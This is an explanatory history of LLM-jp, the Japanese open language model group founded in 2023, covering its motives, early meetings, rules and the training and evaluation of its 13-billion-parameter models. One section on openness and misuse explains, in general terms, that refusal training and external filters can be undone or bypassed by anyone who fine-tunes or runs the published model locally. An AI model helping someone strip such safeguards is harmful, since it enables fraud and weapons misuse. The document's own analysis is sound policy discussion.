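# The founding of LLM-jp, Japan's open language model group, in 2023

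## Why Japanese researchers wanted their own open model in early 2023

LLM-jp is a Japanese research group that builds large language models, the kind of software behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and publishes what goes into them, including the training text. About 30 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, started it in May 2023. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo hosted them. NII's *概要* (2023), a yearly overview, describes the institute as the only one in Japan that specialises in informatics as a whole. NII also runs the country's academic computer network. Sadao Kurohashi, a Kyoto University professor of natural language processing who became NII's director-general in April 2023, convened the group.

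A language model estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Kurohashi (2023), in *ChatGPTの仕組みと社会へのインパクト*, a talk of 3 March on how ChatGPT works, explained the older kind with apples. Take a corpus, meaning a large collection of text, and count. Japanese puts the verb last, so the probability that "ate" completes a sentence about me and an apple is

$$P(\text{ate} \mid \text{I, apple}) = \frac{\text{occurrences of "I apple ate"}}{\text{occurrences of "I apple"}}$$

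"Ate" gets a high probability and "punched" a low one. Counting fails for longer contexts, and Kurohashi (2025) recalled in *Open Data and Generative AI* that models of that era could use only the previous few words. A large language model (LLM) uses a neural network instead. The network represents each word as a long list of numbers, with "apple" close to "mandarin" and far from "car". Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. It starts with pre-training, a long stage on general text, followed by fine-tuning, a shorter stage on questions with good answers that teaches the model to follow instructions. The model reads and predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

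### The panel of 14 March 2023

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than four months later, the board of Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing added a 40-minute emergency panel to its annual meeting, titled "Will ChatGPT end natural language processing?" Kentaro Inui of Tohoku University moderated, and the panellists were Kurohashi, Jun Suzuki of Tohoku University, Hitomi Yanaka of the University of Tokyo, Toshinori Sato of the messaging company LINE, and Miori Sagara, who runs the company Baobab.

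In the panel's slides, *ChatGPTで自然言語処理は終わるのか？*, Suzuki (2023) had gathered what outsiders could find out about ChatGPT, mostly from OpenAI's blog posts and papers. He reported that it had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, compared with nine for TikTok, but he had little other firm information. OpenAI had published no detailed paper, there were few quantitative evaluations, and the company kept changing the service, so a test from December might no longer hold in March. Among the puzzles he listed were why a system built mainly on English worked so well in other languages, and why its answers felt better than those of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, when OpenAI described the two as made in almost the same way.

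Yanaka asked whether ChatGPT understood language systematically, the way a person who understands "John loves Ann" necessarily understands "Ann loves John". Sagara, speaking for business, expected many companies to want to develop their own models.

Kurohashi's answer to the title question was yes. He expected ChatGPT and similar systems to take over the field's traditional tasks within a few years, perhaps within one: splitting Japanese text into words, parsing, recovering the words that speakers leave out, summarising, translating and holding a conversation. A new field would begin, though he wondered whether anyone would still call it natural language processing. Its researchers would focus on people and society, studying emotion, persuasion, the reliability of information, and the education of children who grow up with AI. He said they needed completely open LLMs for that work. He told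 the audience that running ChatGPT down was pointless, and ended with a call to build an open LLM together. He also showed a committee's findings, drawn from interviews with several dozen AI researchers in Japan, that neither universities nor any single Japanese company could easily do this alone. The committee estimated that it would require tens of thousands of graphics processors (GPUs).

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4, about twelve hours later, according to *NLP2023*, an anonymous set of notes on the conference. The writer had just taken comfort in the thought that work combining text with images was probably safe for a while, but GPT-4 accepted images.

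Japanese researchers began to want an open model partly because their field was losing its subject. In NII Today's *Collaboration over Competition* (2024), Kurohashi recalled the mood after ChatGPT's release: "we would get nowhere without studying LLMs first".

### The founders' reasons

LLM-jp (2024), the group's technical paper, gives the official account of its motives. Kurohashi had already presented most of them in his two talks of March 2023, so the group did not make those up later to justify itself. Some of the motives had much more evidence behind them than others.

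Kurohashi's earliest complaint was that a few organisations dominated research on these models, which he said on 3 March was unhealthy. In his *Greeting from the Director General* that April, he called the "growing oligopoly" of international companies a major issue and asked Japan to respond as a nation. A table he had shown in 2022, compiled by Daisuke Kawahara of Waseda University, supported his concern. It listed eleven recent large models, eight of which came from OpenAI, Google, its sister company DeepMind, Meta, or Microsoft with Nvidia. Two others were versions of LINE's HyperCLOVA. The last was BLOOM, from the international research collaboration BigScience, which had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-3. BLOOM was also evidence that researchers who pooled their efforts could build models at that scale.

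The founders' best-supported complaint was about secrecy. OpenAI's own *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withholds the model's size, hardware, training method and how its dataset was built, citing competition and safety. While testing GPT-4, OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a well-known collection of test tasks, had accidentally ended up in the training text, and it dropped BIG-bench from the results. Nobody outside the company could have checked for this without access to the training text. By August, Kurohashi (2023) was saying in a talk at the National Diet Library, *生成AIをめぐる目まぐるしい状況*, that even specialists in language processing did not understand why the models were so clever.

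Open training data would only partly help researchers explain a model's output. Kurohashi conceded in 2025 that tracing an output back through a huge neural network to its basis is difficult in principle. Researchers who have the corpus can, however, search it for passages that resemble the output. This can show whether the model is repeating text from its training data, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

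Another reason was how little Japanese the existing models had been trained on. In March Kurohashi called the Japanese share of ChatGPT's training text overwhelmingly small, without giving a number. By November he was putting it at 0.11% of GPT-3's corpus, in *LLMをめぐる諸課題* (Kurohashi 2023), a talk to machine-translation specialists in which he also called the model's Japanese inferior to its English. LLM-jp's paper repeats the figure and traces it to a file of word counts by language that OpenAI published for GPT-3. GPT-3 dates from 2020, however, and OpenAI has not released the equivalent for GPT-4. Word counts are also an awkward measure for Japanese, which is written without spaces between words. Sam Passaglia's *How well does ChatGPT speak Japanese?* (2023), a blog post by a physicist at the University of Tokyo, gives 0.2%, which is still a tiny share.

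A tiny share did not make for bad Japanese, however. Kurohashi had noticed this himself: on 3 March he remarked that ChatGPT did well considering how little Japanese it had seen. His November talk filed the translation of "eel sentences" under things ChatGPT can do. These are a classic trap for translation software. *Boku wa unagi da* is word for word "I am an eel", and in a restaurant it means "I'll have the eel". In the spring, tests of GPT-4 pointed the same way:

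- On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 79.9% in Japanese and 85.5% in English. GPT-3.5, the model before it, had managed 70.0% in English. The Japanese questions were machine translations, which may have cost GPT-4 some points.
- On a test of common sense written in Japanese from the start, Passaglia found GPT-4 close to the human score of 98.6%, while the best open-source model reached 90.7%. He called his GPT-4 figure an upper bound, since he had retested only the questions that GPT-3 got wrong.
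- Kasai, Kasai and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations*, found that GPT-4 passed all six years of the national exam they tried. The models they tested did sometimes pick answers that Japanese examiners treat as forbidden, such as proposing euthanasia.

The remaining problems with OpenAI's models in Japanese were mostly price, speed and small flaws in the output. OpenAI's software for cutting text into tokens suited English, so "dog" took one token and the single character 犬 took three. The Lord's Prayer took 68 tokens in English and 142 in Japanese. OpenAI charged by the token, and Passaglia reckoned that GPT-4 was about twice as slow and twice as expensive in Japanese. Keisuke Sakaguchi of Tohoku University, who co-wrote the medical-exam study, complained that ChatGPT sometimes produced characters most Japanese people had never seen.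 His complaint appears in *Why Japan Is Building Its Own Version of ChatGPT*, *Scientific American*'s reprint of a *Nature* article from September 2023. The article also reports a ranking of answers to open-ended questions about Japan, in which GPT-4 came first and the best open-source Japanese model fourth. The ranking is somewhat suspect because GPT-4 was also the judge, but Passaglia, who helped to set it up, agreed that Japanese models were "far behind". He thought they lacked resources. If he was right, the flaws in OpenAI's Japanese were a weak argument for building a small academic model, which would have far fewer resources than OpenAI's.

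The founders predicted harm to Japan's culture and economic security, but they did not measure anything to support these predictions. LLM-jp's paper warns that models trained mostly on English could push Japanese culture and activity into the background if they became the world standard, and that complete reliance on foreign models could send Japan's intellectual assets abroad. Some providers were planning to put their servers in Japan and obtain ISMAP, the government's security certification for cloud services, but Kurohashi said in November that this would not remove the concern. A company that types its plans into a chatbot has reason to worry, but it could address that concern by running a capable model on its own machines, whether or not the model is Japanese.

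### Adapting a foreign model instead

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, two months after LLM-jp first met. Anyone could download its parameters, so a Japanese team could continue the pre-training on Japanese text. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) studies this method. The cost of training grows with the number of tokens a model processes, and Meta had already paid for most of them. The adapted model also keeps what it learned from English. LLM-jp's members knew about this route. At the group's meeting on 18 October 2023, according to LLM-jp (2023), a speaker presented ELYZA-japanese-Llama-2-7b, a Japanese model that the company ELYZA had built on Llama 2 and cleared for commercial use.

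In his 2025 essay, Kurohashi argued that Llama 2 and its successor Llama 3 are only partly open. Meta published their design and parameters but not their training corpus. He wrote that fully open models had been limited to English ones of around 10 billion parameters. A team that adapts Llama 2 can document every Japanese page it adds, but it has no definite knowledge of the text Meta used to train the original model.

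Adapting an existing model is probably better for anyone who wants good Japanese at a low price, or a chatbot that keeps company secrets inside the building. But finding out whether a model worked out an answer or had seen it in training requires the whole training corpus, and in 2023 the only way to have that for a strong Japanese model was to train one from scratch. The case for LLM-jp therefore rests mainly on research. The public argument about Japan's language and security was easier to explain to a newspaper or a ministry, but it supports a Japanese-owned or downloadable model more than a fully open one.

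### Other Japanese models and the government

The project most similar to LLM-jp that spring was an effort to train LLMs on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer then among the world's fastest. According to AIwire's *Tokyo Tech, Tohoku University, Fujitsu, and RIKEN Start Collaboration* (2023), the four partners announced the project on 22 May and planned to run it until March 2024. Inui, the moderator of the March panel, promised an open-source model, built mainly on Japanese data and free for commercial use. Researchers would be able to trace its training data to study bias and false statements, which was close to LLM-jp's own argument. The partners planned to publish their results in fiscal 2024, which in Japan starts in April, while The Japan News' *Supercomputer Fugaku to train AI in Japanese language model* (2023) gave the end of March 2024 for a free release.

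Companies shared less of their work. LINE kept HyperCLOVA closed. In May, the internet company CyberAgent (with OpenCALM) and the start-up rinna offered Japanese models for download. These were more open than GPT-4, but by Kurohashi's account of which models had made everything public, neither was fully open. The Fugaku partners nevertheless named CyberAgent as a possible collaborator, and CyberAgent staff spoke at LLM-jp's second meeting in June.

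The government was courting OpenAI while also backing domestic work. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida received OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at his office on 10 April. The Fugaku project used computing time that the state reserves for national policy. In May Japan hosted the G7 summit that launched the Hiroshima AI Process, an effort to agree international rules for AI. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act already let developers train on copyrighted works without permission, unless this would unreasonably harm the owners' interests. LLM-jp held its first meeting on 15 May, a week before the Fugaku announcement, with 29 people attending. Kurohashi opened it by discussing the group's purpose and the state of national policy.

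## The first meetings and the group's rules, May to October 2023

LLM-jp had no work of its own to report at its first meeting, on 15 May 2023, and the talks mostly reviewed what others had done. After Kurohashi's opening, three researchers surveyed existing language models: Daisuke Kawahara of Waseda University, Saku Sugawara of NII, and Shuhei Kurita of RIKEN, a large state research institute. Speakers from four organisations then described their own attempts to build models: Kawahara again for Waseda, Keisuke Sakaguchi for Tohoku University, Toshinori Sato for LINE, and Hiroya Takamura for AIST, a national institute for industrial technology.

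Kurohashi listed the programmes and attendance of the first five meetings in his November 2023 slides. The working groups in the table are the teams that divide up LLM-jp's work.

| Date (2023) | People | Reports on the group's own work | Companies giving talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 May | 29 | None | LINE |
| 19 June | 65 | One joint session | Retrieva, CyberAgent |
| 20 July | 150 | Four working groups | None |
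| 4 September | 123 | Four working groups | NVIDIA, Stability AI Japan |
| 18 October | 168 | Four working groups | Turing, ELYZA, Preferred Networks |

By June the members were discussing how to run the group and how to use mdx, a cloud computing platform that nine universities and two research institutes operate together. From July each working group gave its own progress report. The meetings still included surveys. Sakae Mizuki of the Tokyo Institute of Technology opened the September meeting with one on training a model to imitate another model's answers.

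Companies took part from the start, and some were building models that would compete with LLM-jp's. In October, Hiroaki Mikami of Preferred Networks described the pre-training of PLaMo-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. Two days later, LLM-jp released its first model, which was the same size.

The September programme also included a talk by Taichi Kakinuma, a lawyer at the firm STORIA, on copyright and building generative AI. Copyright probably mattered more to LLM-jp than to a developer that keeps its corpus private, because LLM-jp planned to publish its training text. A month earlier, at the National Diet Library, Kurohashi had called the copyright problem serious for illustrations. For text, he guessed that the models did not unfairly harm copyright owners, but said that settling the question would require understanding how LLMs work. At a briefing for journalists that year, he asked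 newspapers to contribute their articles. The group could then test whether a model copied them word for word or put their content into new sentences.

Most people attended online. The June meeting had 15 people in the room and about 50 online, and by October there were 25 in the room and about 140 online (LLM-jp, 2023). Since nearly all the growth was online, attendance is a better measure of interest than of how many people were doing the work. The July meeting was on Thursday the 20th, according to Kurohashi's slides. LLM-jp (2023) gives the date as "Thursday July 22", but 22 July was a Saturday that year.

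### Who founded LLM-jp

Kurohashi and NII describe the founding slightly differently. In his November 2023 slides, Kurohashi wrote that about 30 volunteers from natural language processing held a study meeting. In *LLM-jp/NII-LLMC*, Kurohashi (2025) again described a "volunteer study group".

NII gave itself a larger role in *The Challenge to Generative AI*, the September 2023 issue of its magazine NII Today. The issue has an article titled "The Newly Launched LLM Study Group", and the introduction to the Japanese version credits NII with launching the group. In its press release for the first model, *Development of the Large Language Model "LLM-jp-13B" with 13 Billion Parameters*, NII described its role more modestly, as "hosting" the group since May.

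Both accounts can be true, because the Japanese word in Kurohashi's slides, *yūshi*, means people who take part because they want to and doesn't specify who invited them. Sugawara told the magazine that researchers from around Japan had answered Kurohashi's call. Akiko Aizawa, NII's deputy director, said that the March panel had strengthened the wish to work together. Kurohashi was both a language-processing researcher and the head of NII, a post he had held for about six weeks when the group first met.

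Sugawara, one of the younger members, gave a practical reason for joining. Just running the largest freely available model took a server costing around 10 million yen (then about $70,000), which many Japanese laboratories could not afford. If researchers pooled their computers, data and code, students could take part as well.

NII provided the meeting place, and LLM-jp lists an office address and a press contact there. NII also shared the cost of computing for the first model with RIKEN's AI centre and JHPCN, a network of university computing centres. But professors from other universities led all three of the original working groups. It is probably fairest to say that Kurohashi founded LLM-jp with NII's backing, and that researchers employed elsewhere directed most of the technical work. NII's role has since grown, and its research centre, which opened in April 2024, now runs the group.

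### The three rules

Kurohashi's November slides set out what LLM-jp had agreed to do:

- Build a large model that is open and strong in Japanese, and work out how LLMs function.
- Publish all models, data, tools and technical documents, including the course of discussions and the failures.
- Admit anyone who agrees with this purpose.

Most of this was public by the end of the summer. On 2 August Kurohashi promised to open up everything, including the corpus and the training process, and the September issue of NII Today added discussions and failures to the list. On its English website, the group makes a more modest commitment to release "models, tools, technical materials, etc." and doesn't mention failures.

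The members seem to have kept the promise about discussions fairly well. The group's web pages for the June, July and October meetings list a total of 23 items and link to materials for 20. One of the three items without materials is Kurohashi's June session on how to run the group. That gap is unfortunate for anyone studying the founding, since the members may well have argued about the rules in that session.

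Kurohashi told the journalists that researchers and company staff could all join on the one condition that they accepted open discussions, and he credited this policy with the group's growth. He expected that a company wanting a model specialised for its own field might have to arrange that separately. The condition makes it easy for companies to come and listen, but they can't contribute anything they need to keep secret.

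LLM-jp also charges nothing for what it releases, as NII (2025) confirmed in written answers to questions from a symposium in November 2025. Each part of the corpus has its own licence, so a company that wants to reuse the whole corpus has to check the terms of every part.

### How the working groups divided the job

The three original groups corresponded to successive stages of building a model. Kawahara led the corpus group, which gathered and cleaned the text for pre-training and built the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Jun Suzuki of Tohoku University led the model-building group, which converted the corpus into a form that computers could load quickly, ran the pre-training, and converted the resulting model into a format suitable for fine-tuning.

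Yusuke Miyao of the University of Tokyo led the tuning and evaluation group, which trained the model to follow instructions and built tests to evaluate it. Few test collections for Japanese LLMs existed, so the group rewrote datasets from older tasks, such as reading comprehension, as questions with set answers. It also published the testing software, which let developers outside LLM-jp run the same tests on their own models.

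Suzuki's team could not begin the main pre-training until Kawahara's team delivered the corpus and tokenizer in August. Suzuki's team also asked Kawahara's for a selection of the best text to use at the end of the training. Members kept in touch through weekly online meetings and the messaging service Slack.

LLM-jp wrote in 2024 that a fourth group, for computing infrastructure, was formed after the other three. It must have formed soon after, because it was already reporting on 20 July as the "mdx Working Group". The group chose mdx largely because the platform had just begun official operation in May 2023 and still had GPUs available. Yohei Kuga of the University of Tokyo gave the infrastructure reports, once with his colleague Toyotaro Suzumura. In its press release, NII also credited Kenjiro Taura, who directed the university's Information Technology Center, for work on mdx, and Rio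 Yokota of the Tokyo Institute of Technology for methods of spreading the training across many processors.

### Openness and misuse

The main objection to publishing everything is that it helps people who want to do harm. Anyone can download an open model and use it to write scam messages, and its makers cannot take the copy back.

Kurohashi's comparisons suggest that he has come to take misuse more seriously. At the 2023 briefing he likened a language model to a kitchen knife, which can make a good meal or injure someone, and said that society needed a framework for using such models safely. In his 2025 article he wrote that people can buy kitchen knives without a permit, but that a society where they could buy handguns without one would be worrying, and that generative AI is arguably at the handgun's level. The misuses that concerned him included fraud, fake news and the manipulation of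 public opinion. He considered two others more serious: hacking programs, and help with developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The same article defends LLM-jp's policy of publishing everything. Kurohashi blames closed development for many of the public's fears about AI, including those about safety and copyright. He is partly right, since outsiders can look for harmful material in a corpus only if it is published. But he doesn't explain why a technology on the level of a handgun should be available to anyone without a permit. He describes several safeguards without discussing what happens to them when a user retrains the model.

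One method is to train the model to refuse. Developers collect questions that a malicious user might ask, write answers that decline and give a reason, and fine-tune the model on them. Kurohashi notes that the model then also refuses similar questions, to a certain extent. LLM-jp tried a version of this with its second model, released in April 2024, using 762 sensitive questions with model answers. Three people then rated the model's replies to 61 other questions. The training reduced the number of unsafe replies from 42 to 32, and repeating the training questions 16 times reduced it to 29. This was an improvement on a small test, but the model still gave unsafe replies to almost half the questions, even though nobody had tampered with it.

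Later models did much better. In November 2025 Kurohashi reported that one of them had beaten a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a Japanese safety test derived from the same collection of questions. However, the test measures only the model as released, and anyone with the parameters can fine-tune it again to comply with harmful requests. Users may not even need to undo the safety training, because LLM-jp also publishes the base model from before any fine-tuning, along with tuning data and a tool for fine-tuning.

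Another of Kurohashi's safeguards is a filter outside the model that checks the questions going in and the answers coming out. This suits a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers, where users can't switch the filter off, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave it out.

In his article, he also looks to laws and guidelines, including the European Union's AI Act and the Hiroshima AI Process. Unlike refusal training and filters, these still cover someone who retrains the model and runs it on their own computer, because they apply to people. If the police can find a scammer, a court can punish them whichever model they used. But laws work slowly and mostly after the harm is done, so they help little when the harm involves a weapon.

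The objection was fairly weak for the model of October 2023. NII rated its performance as comparable to that of Japanese models already released, and Llama 2 had been available for download since July, so a scammer would have gained very little from LLM-jp's release. NII also warned that it had not tuned the model for safety and did not intend it for practical services as it stood. The danger comes mostly from publishing the parameters, which Meta and several Japanese companies were doing too. LLM-jp differed by also publishing the corpus, which is much more useful to a researcher than to a scammer.

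This defence gets weaker as the group's models become more capable. The group's three rules set no level of ability at which publication would stop, so the promise to publish would cover even a model that could help someone build a weapon. The founders were aware of safety, and NII Today listed it among the problems for the group to study, but none of the first five meetings had a session devoted to it. A safety working group, led by Satoshi Sekine of NII, first appears in the programme for 29 November (LLM-jp, 2023), nearly six weeks after the first model came out.

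## How the group trained its first model

LLM-jp released its first model, LLM-jp-13B, on 20 October 2023, five months after the first meeting. LLM-jp admitted in its 2024 paper that when the work began, nobody in Jun Suzuki's model-building group had solid experience of training a model with more than 10 billion parameters on more than ten machines. According to slides that Suzuki showed in December 2023, the target was a 13-billion-parameter Japanese model with reasonable performance by autumn or winter. The members mainly wanted to go through the whole process once, as soon as possible. They usually used whatever was ready and reliable, even where something else might have produced a better model.

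LINE had already built larger models than this one, although Rio Yokota told NII Today in 2024 that nobody in Japan had built a model of this size at the time. But LINE had not released HyperCLOVA, and the largest Japanese model that anyone could download in May 2023 had about 7 billion parameters, so Suzuki's group had little local experience to draw on.

### Choosing and cleaning the text

To decide how much text it needed, the group followed the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 result from DeepMind. Researchers there had found that developers with a fixed amount of computing get the best model from about 20 tokens of text per parameter:

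$$20 \times 13\text{ billion} = 260\text{ billion tokens}$$

A model keeps improving after that point. Suzuki showed the training curve on a slide and asked whether the error would have kept falling. By November 2025, he was reporting LLM-jp experiments that trained models of 7.7 billion parameters or fewer on 19.1 trillion tokens, more than 60 times as much text.

Daisuke Kawahara's corpus group assembled the training data from existing collections: Wikipedia in Japanese and English, the Japanese part of mC4 (web pages in many languages), the Pile (English text) and the Stack (program code). After cleaning, the Japanese text came to about 137 billion tokens, almost all of it from web pages and only about one billion from Wikipedia. The group sampled 130 billion tokens of Japanese, 130 billion of English and 10 billion of code from these sources, for a total of 270 billion.

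The Japanese pages in mC4 needed the most cleaning. The group's software removed pages from web domains rarely used in Japan and pages containing toxic or offensive words. It also removed those without any hiragana or katakana, the two phonetic scripts that appear in almost all Japanese text and not in Chinese. It then deleted web addresses and code from the remaining pages. According to Kawahara, the domain filter came from the company Retrieva and the harmful-word filter from LINE.

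Kawahara's group ran the filters again with stricter settings to make the selection that Suzuki's group had requested for the end of the training. This added 27 billion tokens and brought the total to 297 billion, which NII announced as approximately 300 billion. The model card, a page of basic facts that LLM-jp published with the model, also lists ten portions of 27 to 28 billion tokens each, followed by the final 27 billion. NII put the Japanese share at 145 billion tokens, more than the cleaned Japanese corpus contained, so the group must have trained the model on some of the Japanese text twice.

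### Building the tokenizer

LLM-jp needed a tokenizer that handled Japanese more economically than OpenAI's did. The corpus group started from the design that the Fugaku project had developed, and built its own version in four steps:

1. It split the Japanese text into words with MeCab, a standard program for the purpose. Otherwise the tokenizer would have learned long phrases that recur on websites, such as browser instructions, as single tokens.
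2. It built separate vocabularies of 30,000 tokens for Japanese, 20,000 for English and 10,000 for code.
3. It merged the three and removed duplicates, which left 50,570 tokens.
4. It recalculated a score for every token, using the original text without MeCab's word boundaries. The finished tokenizer cuts a sentence in whichever way gives the best combined score, so users don't need MeCab.

Building the vocabularies separately let the group decide how much space each language got. But to save space, the group gave every symbol its own token, and the tokenizer split English and code into too many tokens.

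### Software and design

Each GPU on mdx, the academic cloud platform, had 40 gigabytes of memory. According to Suzuki's slides, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters need 700 gigabytes, or four bytes each. At that rate, a 13-billion-parameter model needs 52 gigabytes, not counting working space for training. The group therefore needed software that could split one model across several GPUs.

The group had no time to write its own training software. Members tested three free packages, Megatron-DeepSpeed, GPT-NeoX and LLM Foundry, with one person in charge of each, and found no clear winner on speed or stability. They chose Megatron-DeepSpeed, which several of them had used before. People who worked on Microsoft's DeepSpeed had also been attending LLM-jp from the beginning. The team then tried many ways of dividing up the model and the text, measured how many calculations per second each achieved,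 and kept the fastest stable one.

The team used the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, although newer designs were available. Most researchers run models with a free library called Transformers, and Megatron-DeepSpeed's script for converting models to that library handled only models of the GPT-2 type. The team could have written another script, but it decided that GPT-2 was the safest choice for a first attempt with limited resources.

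### The training run

The infrastructure group had set up 16 machines with eight GPUs each, 128 in total. GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange results, and on this cluster some of that data was lost. The network switch was supposed to spread traffic over several equally short routes, but this did not work properly for the type of message the GPUs were sending. The group could not fix the fault before training was due to start, so it went ahead with 12 machines and 96 GPUs.

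The smaller cluster processed an average of 170,000 tokens per second, which gave the team its forecast:

$$\frac{270\text{ billion tokens}}{170{,}000\text{ tokens per second}} \approx 441\text{ hours} \approx 18.4\text{ days}$$

The team began training in earnest around the end of August. It thought going straight to 13 billion parameters was risky, so it first did a trial run with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, which LLM-jp later released as well.

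The team also had to choose a learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of text changes the parameters. Developers commonly start high and lower the rate along a cosine curve:

$$r(t) = r_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Here $t$ is the number of tokens processed so far and $T$ is the number planned. The team expected the corpus to grow, so it set $T$ at a trillion. On that curve, the learning rate after 270 billion tokens would have fallen only about 17% of the way from its maximum to its minimum. The team therefore lowered the rate quickly to its final value while the model trained on the last 27 billion tokens, which were specially selected.

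The main run took 26 days. It stopped several times, and someone had to restart it by hand. Suzuki listed freezes that nobody could explain and errors in saving checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model from which training can resume. LLM-jp estimated that a run without trouble would have taken about 21 days, so the stoppages added about five. The rest of the difference from the forecast comes mostly from the amount of text selected, since training on 297 billion tokens at the same speed takes 20.2 days.

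NII, RIKEN's AI centre and JHPCN shared the cost of using mdx, but NII's announcement does not give the amount. In a later talk, Suzuki priced a machine with eight GPUs of the same type at $987 a day on Google's cloud. At that rate, 12 machines for 26 days would cost about $308,000. This estimate is rough because Google's GPUs had twice the memory and the total excludes the tests and the rehearsal.

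### Results of the first model

NII presented LLM-jp-13B as an early-stage model on a par with earlier Japanese ones, without safety tuning and not meant for practical services.

Miyao's group tested the model with llm-jp-eval, its own collection of Japanese tasks, on which a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.382 before fine-tuning, and one fine-tuned version scored 0.536. The higher score is misleading because much of that version's fine-tuning data came from jaster, a collection of older datasets that the group had rewritten, and several of the tests drew on the same datasets. The group kept the test questions out of the training data, but the model had still practised on similar ones.

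The same version did badly on open-ended questions. When GPT-4 compared its answers to 80 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, it won only 6.9% of the time. Most jaster answers are very short, and the model had probably learned to give short answers too. In February 2024 LLM-jp released version 1.1, which used the same pre-trained model but dropped jaster and added 2,903 Japanese instructions that people had written from scratch, along with English ones. One version 1.1 model scored only 0.365 on llm-jp-eval but won 60% of the comparisons, which is surely the more relevant result for a chatbot.

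The model was weak in English. In November 2023 its best version averaged 0.386 on six English benchmarks, while ELYZA's Japanese adaptation of Llama 2 averaged 0.505 with about half as many parameters. LLM-jp concluded that continuing to train an English model works better for English tasks.

LLM-jp published all the components as promised, including the code that built the corpus. It released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Version 1.0 had 27,866 downloads by July 2024, according to NII Today.

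### Version 2.0

LLM-jp began work on a successor in January 2024, according to NII (2024), and released it on 30 April. This time the members ran experiments before choosing a design.

They replaced the Japanese web text first. They used Uzushio, a tool from the company Works Applications, to process copies of the web that Common Crawl had archived between 2013 and mid-2023. They removed near-duplicates, pages consisting mostly of links, and passages that a small language model rated as unlikely Japanese. This left 285.5 billion tokens, about twice as much Japanese as before. They used around 130 billion of them.

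In a trial with 7-billion-parameter models, training on the new text gave almost the same llm-jp-eval score as training on the Swallow corpus, which another team had used to adapt Llama 2 to Japanese. On open-ended questions, the new text gave a higher win rate, 43.5% against 35.4%. Doubling the vocabulary made no clear difference. The best model in the trials had 13 billion parameters, and LLM-jp adopted it as version 2.0.

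According to an LLM-jp blog post, the members also switched to the design of Meta's Llama, which encodes the distance between tokens. Kenjiro Taura fixed the network fault, so all 128 GPUs could work together.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 20 October 2023 | 30 April 2024 |
| Tokens in pre-training | 297 billion | 255 billion |
| Main Japanese source | mC4 | Common Crawl, newly filtered |
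| Design | GPT-2 | Llama |
| Maximum length of text | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Vocabulary | 50,570 tokens | 96,867 tokens |
| GPUs | 96 | 128 |
| llm-jp-eval, before fine-tuning | 0.382 | 0.405 |
| Best win rate against GPT-3.5 | 28.1% | 71.9% |

NII's *Development of the Large Language Model "LLM-jp-13B v2.0"* (2024) reports significant improvements in all evaluations. This is true of the average scores, but before fine-tuning, the new model beat the old one on only seven of the nine types of task in llm-jp-eval. It did worse on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On exam questions with four possible answers, both models scored about 0.25, which is about what random guessing would score.

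Better fine-tuning probably explains most of the rise in the win rate, because version 1.1 had already reached 60.9% at its best with the old pre-trained model. Version 2.0 also had more fine-tuning data, so the new corpus and design may not account for all of the last 11 points. NII still did not intend the model for practical services.

### Tracing answers back to the corpus

When NII announced the first model, LLM-jp was still developing a search tool for the corpus. A month later Kurohashi showed a version that searched in two ways. One method looks for the same strings of words, which helps detect copying. The other compares meanings, using lists of numbers that represent each text. With a suitable multilingual model, it can also find related passages in another language. By December members could use the tool from Slack. It returned the top three results from each method and showed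 when the model had processed them during training.

In June 2024 Kurohashi gave an example about the old Japanese belief that catfish thrash about before an earthquake. The search found a web page on earthquake science that the model had read at step 168 of 61,000 training steps, and a Wikipedia article from step 28,955. Kurohashi told NII Today that this kind of search could identify which part of the text an answer was based on. In his slides, Kawahara more carefully described the results as documents that appear to be the basis. His wording is better because a model may have read many passages about catfish, and a search can't show which of them influenced the answer.

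The published corpus also let researchers measure how much of the training text the model had memorised. In a 2024 study of version 1.0, Kawahara, Hirokazu Kiyomaru, Issa Sugiura and Kurohashi gave the model the beginning of a passage from that text and checked whether it produced the rest almost word for word. It almost never did so for passages that appeared fewer than ten times. For passages that appeared between 10 and 100 times, it did so in up to 60% of cases, when the opening was long and the passage came late in training. Memorisation of even frequent passages gradually faded if they appeared early in training.

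The researchers could study this forgetting because Suzuki's group had saved the exact order of the model's training text. Kurohashi had asked whether a model would copy newspaper articles. The results suggest that LLM-jp-13B was unlikely to reproduce an article that appeared once in the corpus, but might well repeat one that dozens of websites had copied.

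## From 30 researchers to 2,500 participants and a national centre

LLM-jp had over 500 participants when NII announced the first model in October 2023. By April 2024 it had over 1,000, according to NII's *Research and Development Center for Large Language Models Established* (2024). The latest figure, over 2,800 people from more than 700 organisations, is from Kurohashi's progress report to an education ministry committee on 30 July, *「生成AIモデルの透明性・信頼性の確保に向けた研究開発拠点形成事業」令和7年度実績報告* (2026).

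| Date | Participants | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | about 30 | LLM-jp |
| October 2023 | over 500 | NII's press release |
| April 2024 | over 1,000 | NII |
| May 2024 | over 1,200 | Kurohashi |
| June 2024 | over 1,500 | LLM-jp |
| July 2024 | over 1,600 | NII Today |
| January 2025 | about 2,000 | Kurohashi |
| June 2025 | over 2,300 | Kurohashi |
| November 2025 | 2,500 | Kurohashi |
| July 2026 | over 2,800 | Kurohashi |

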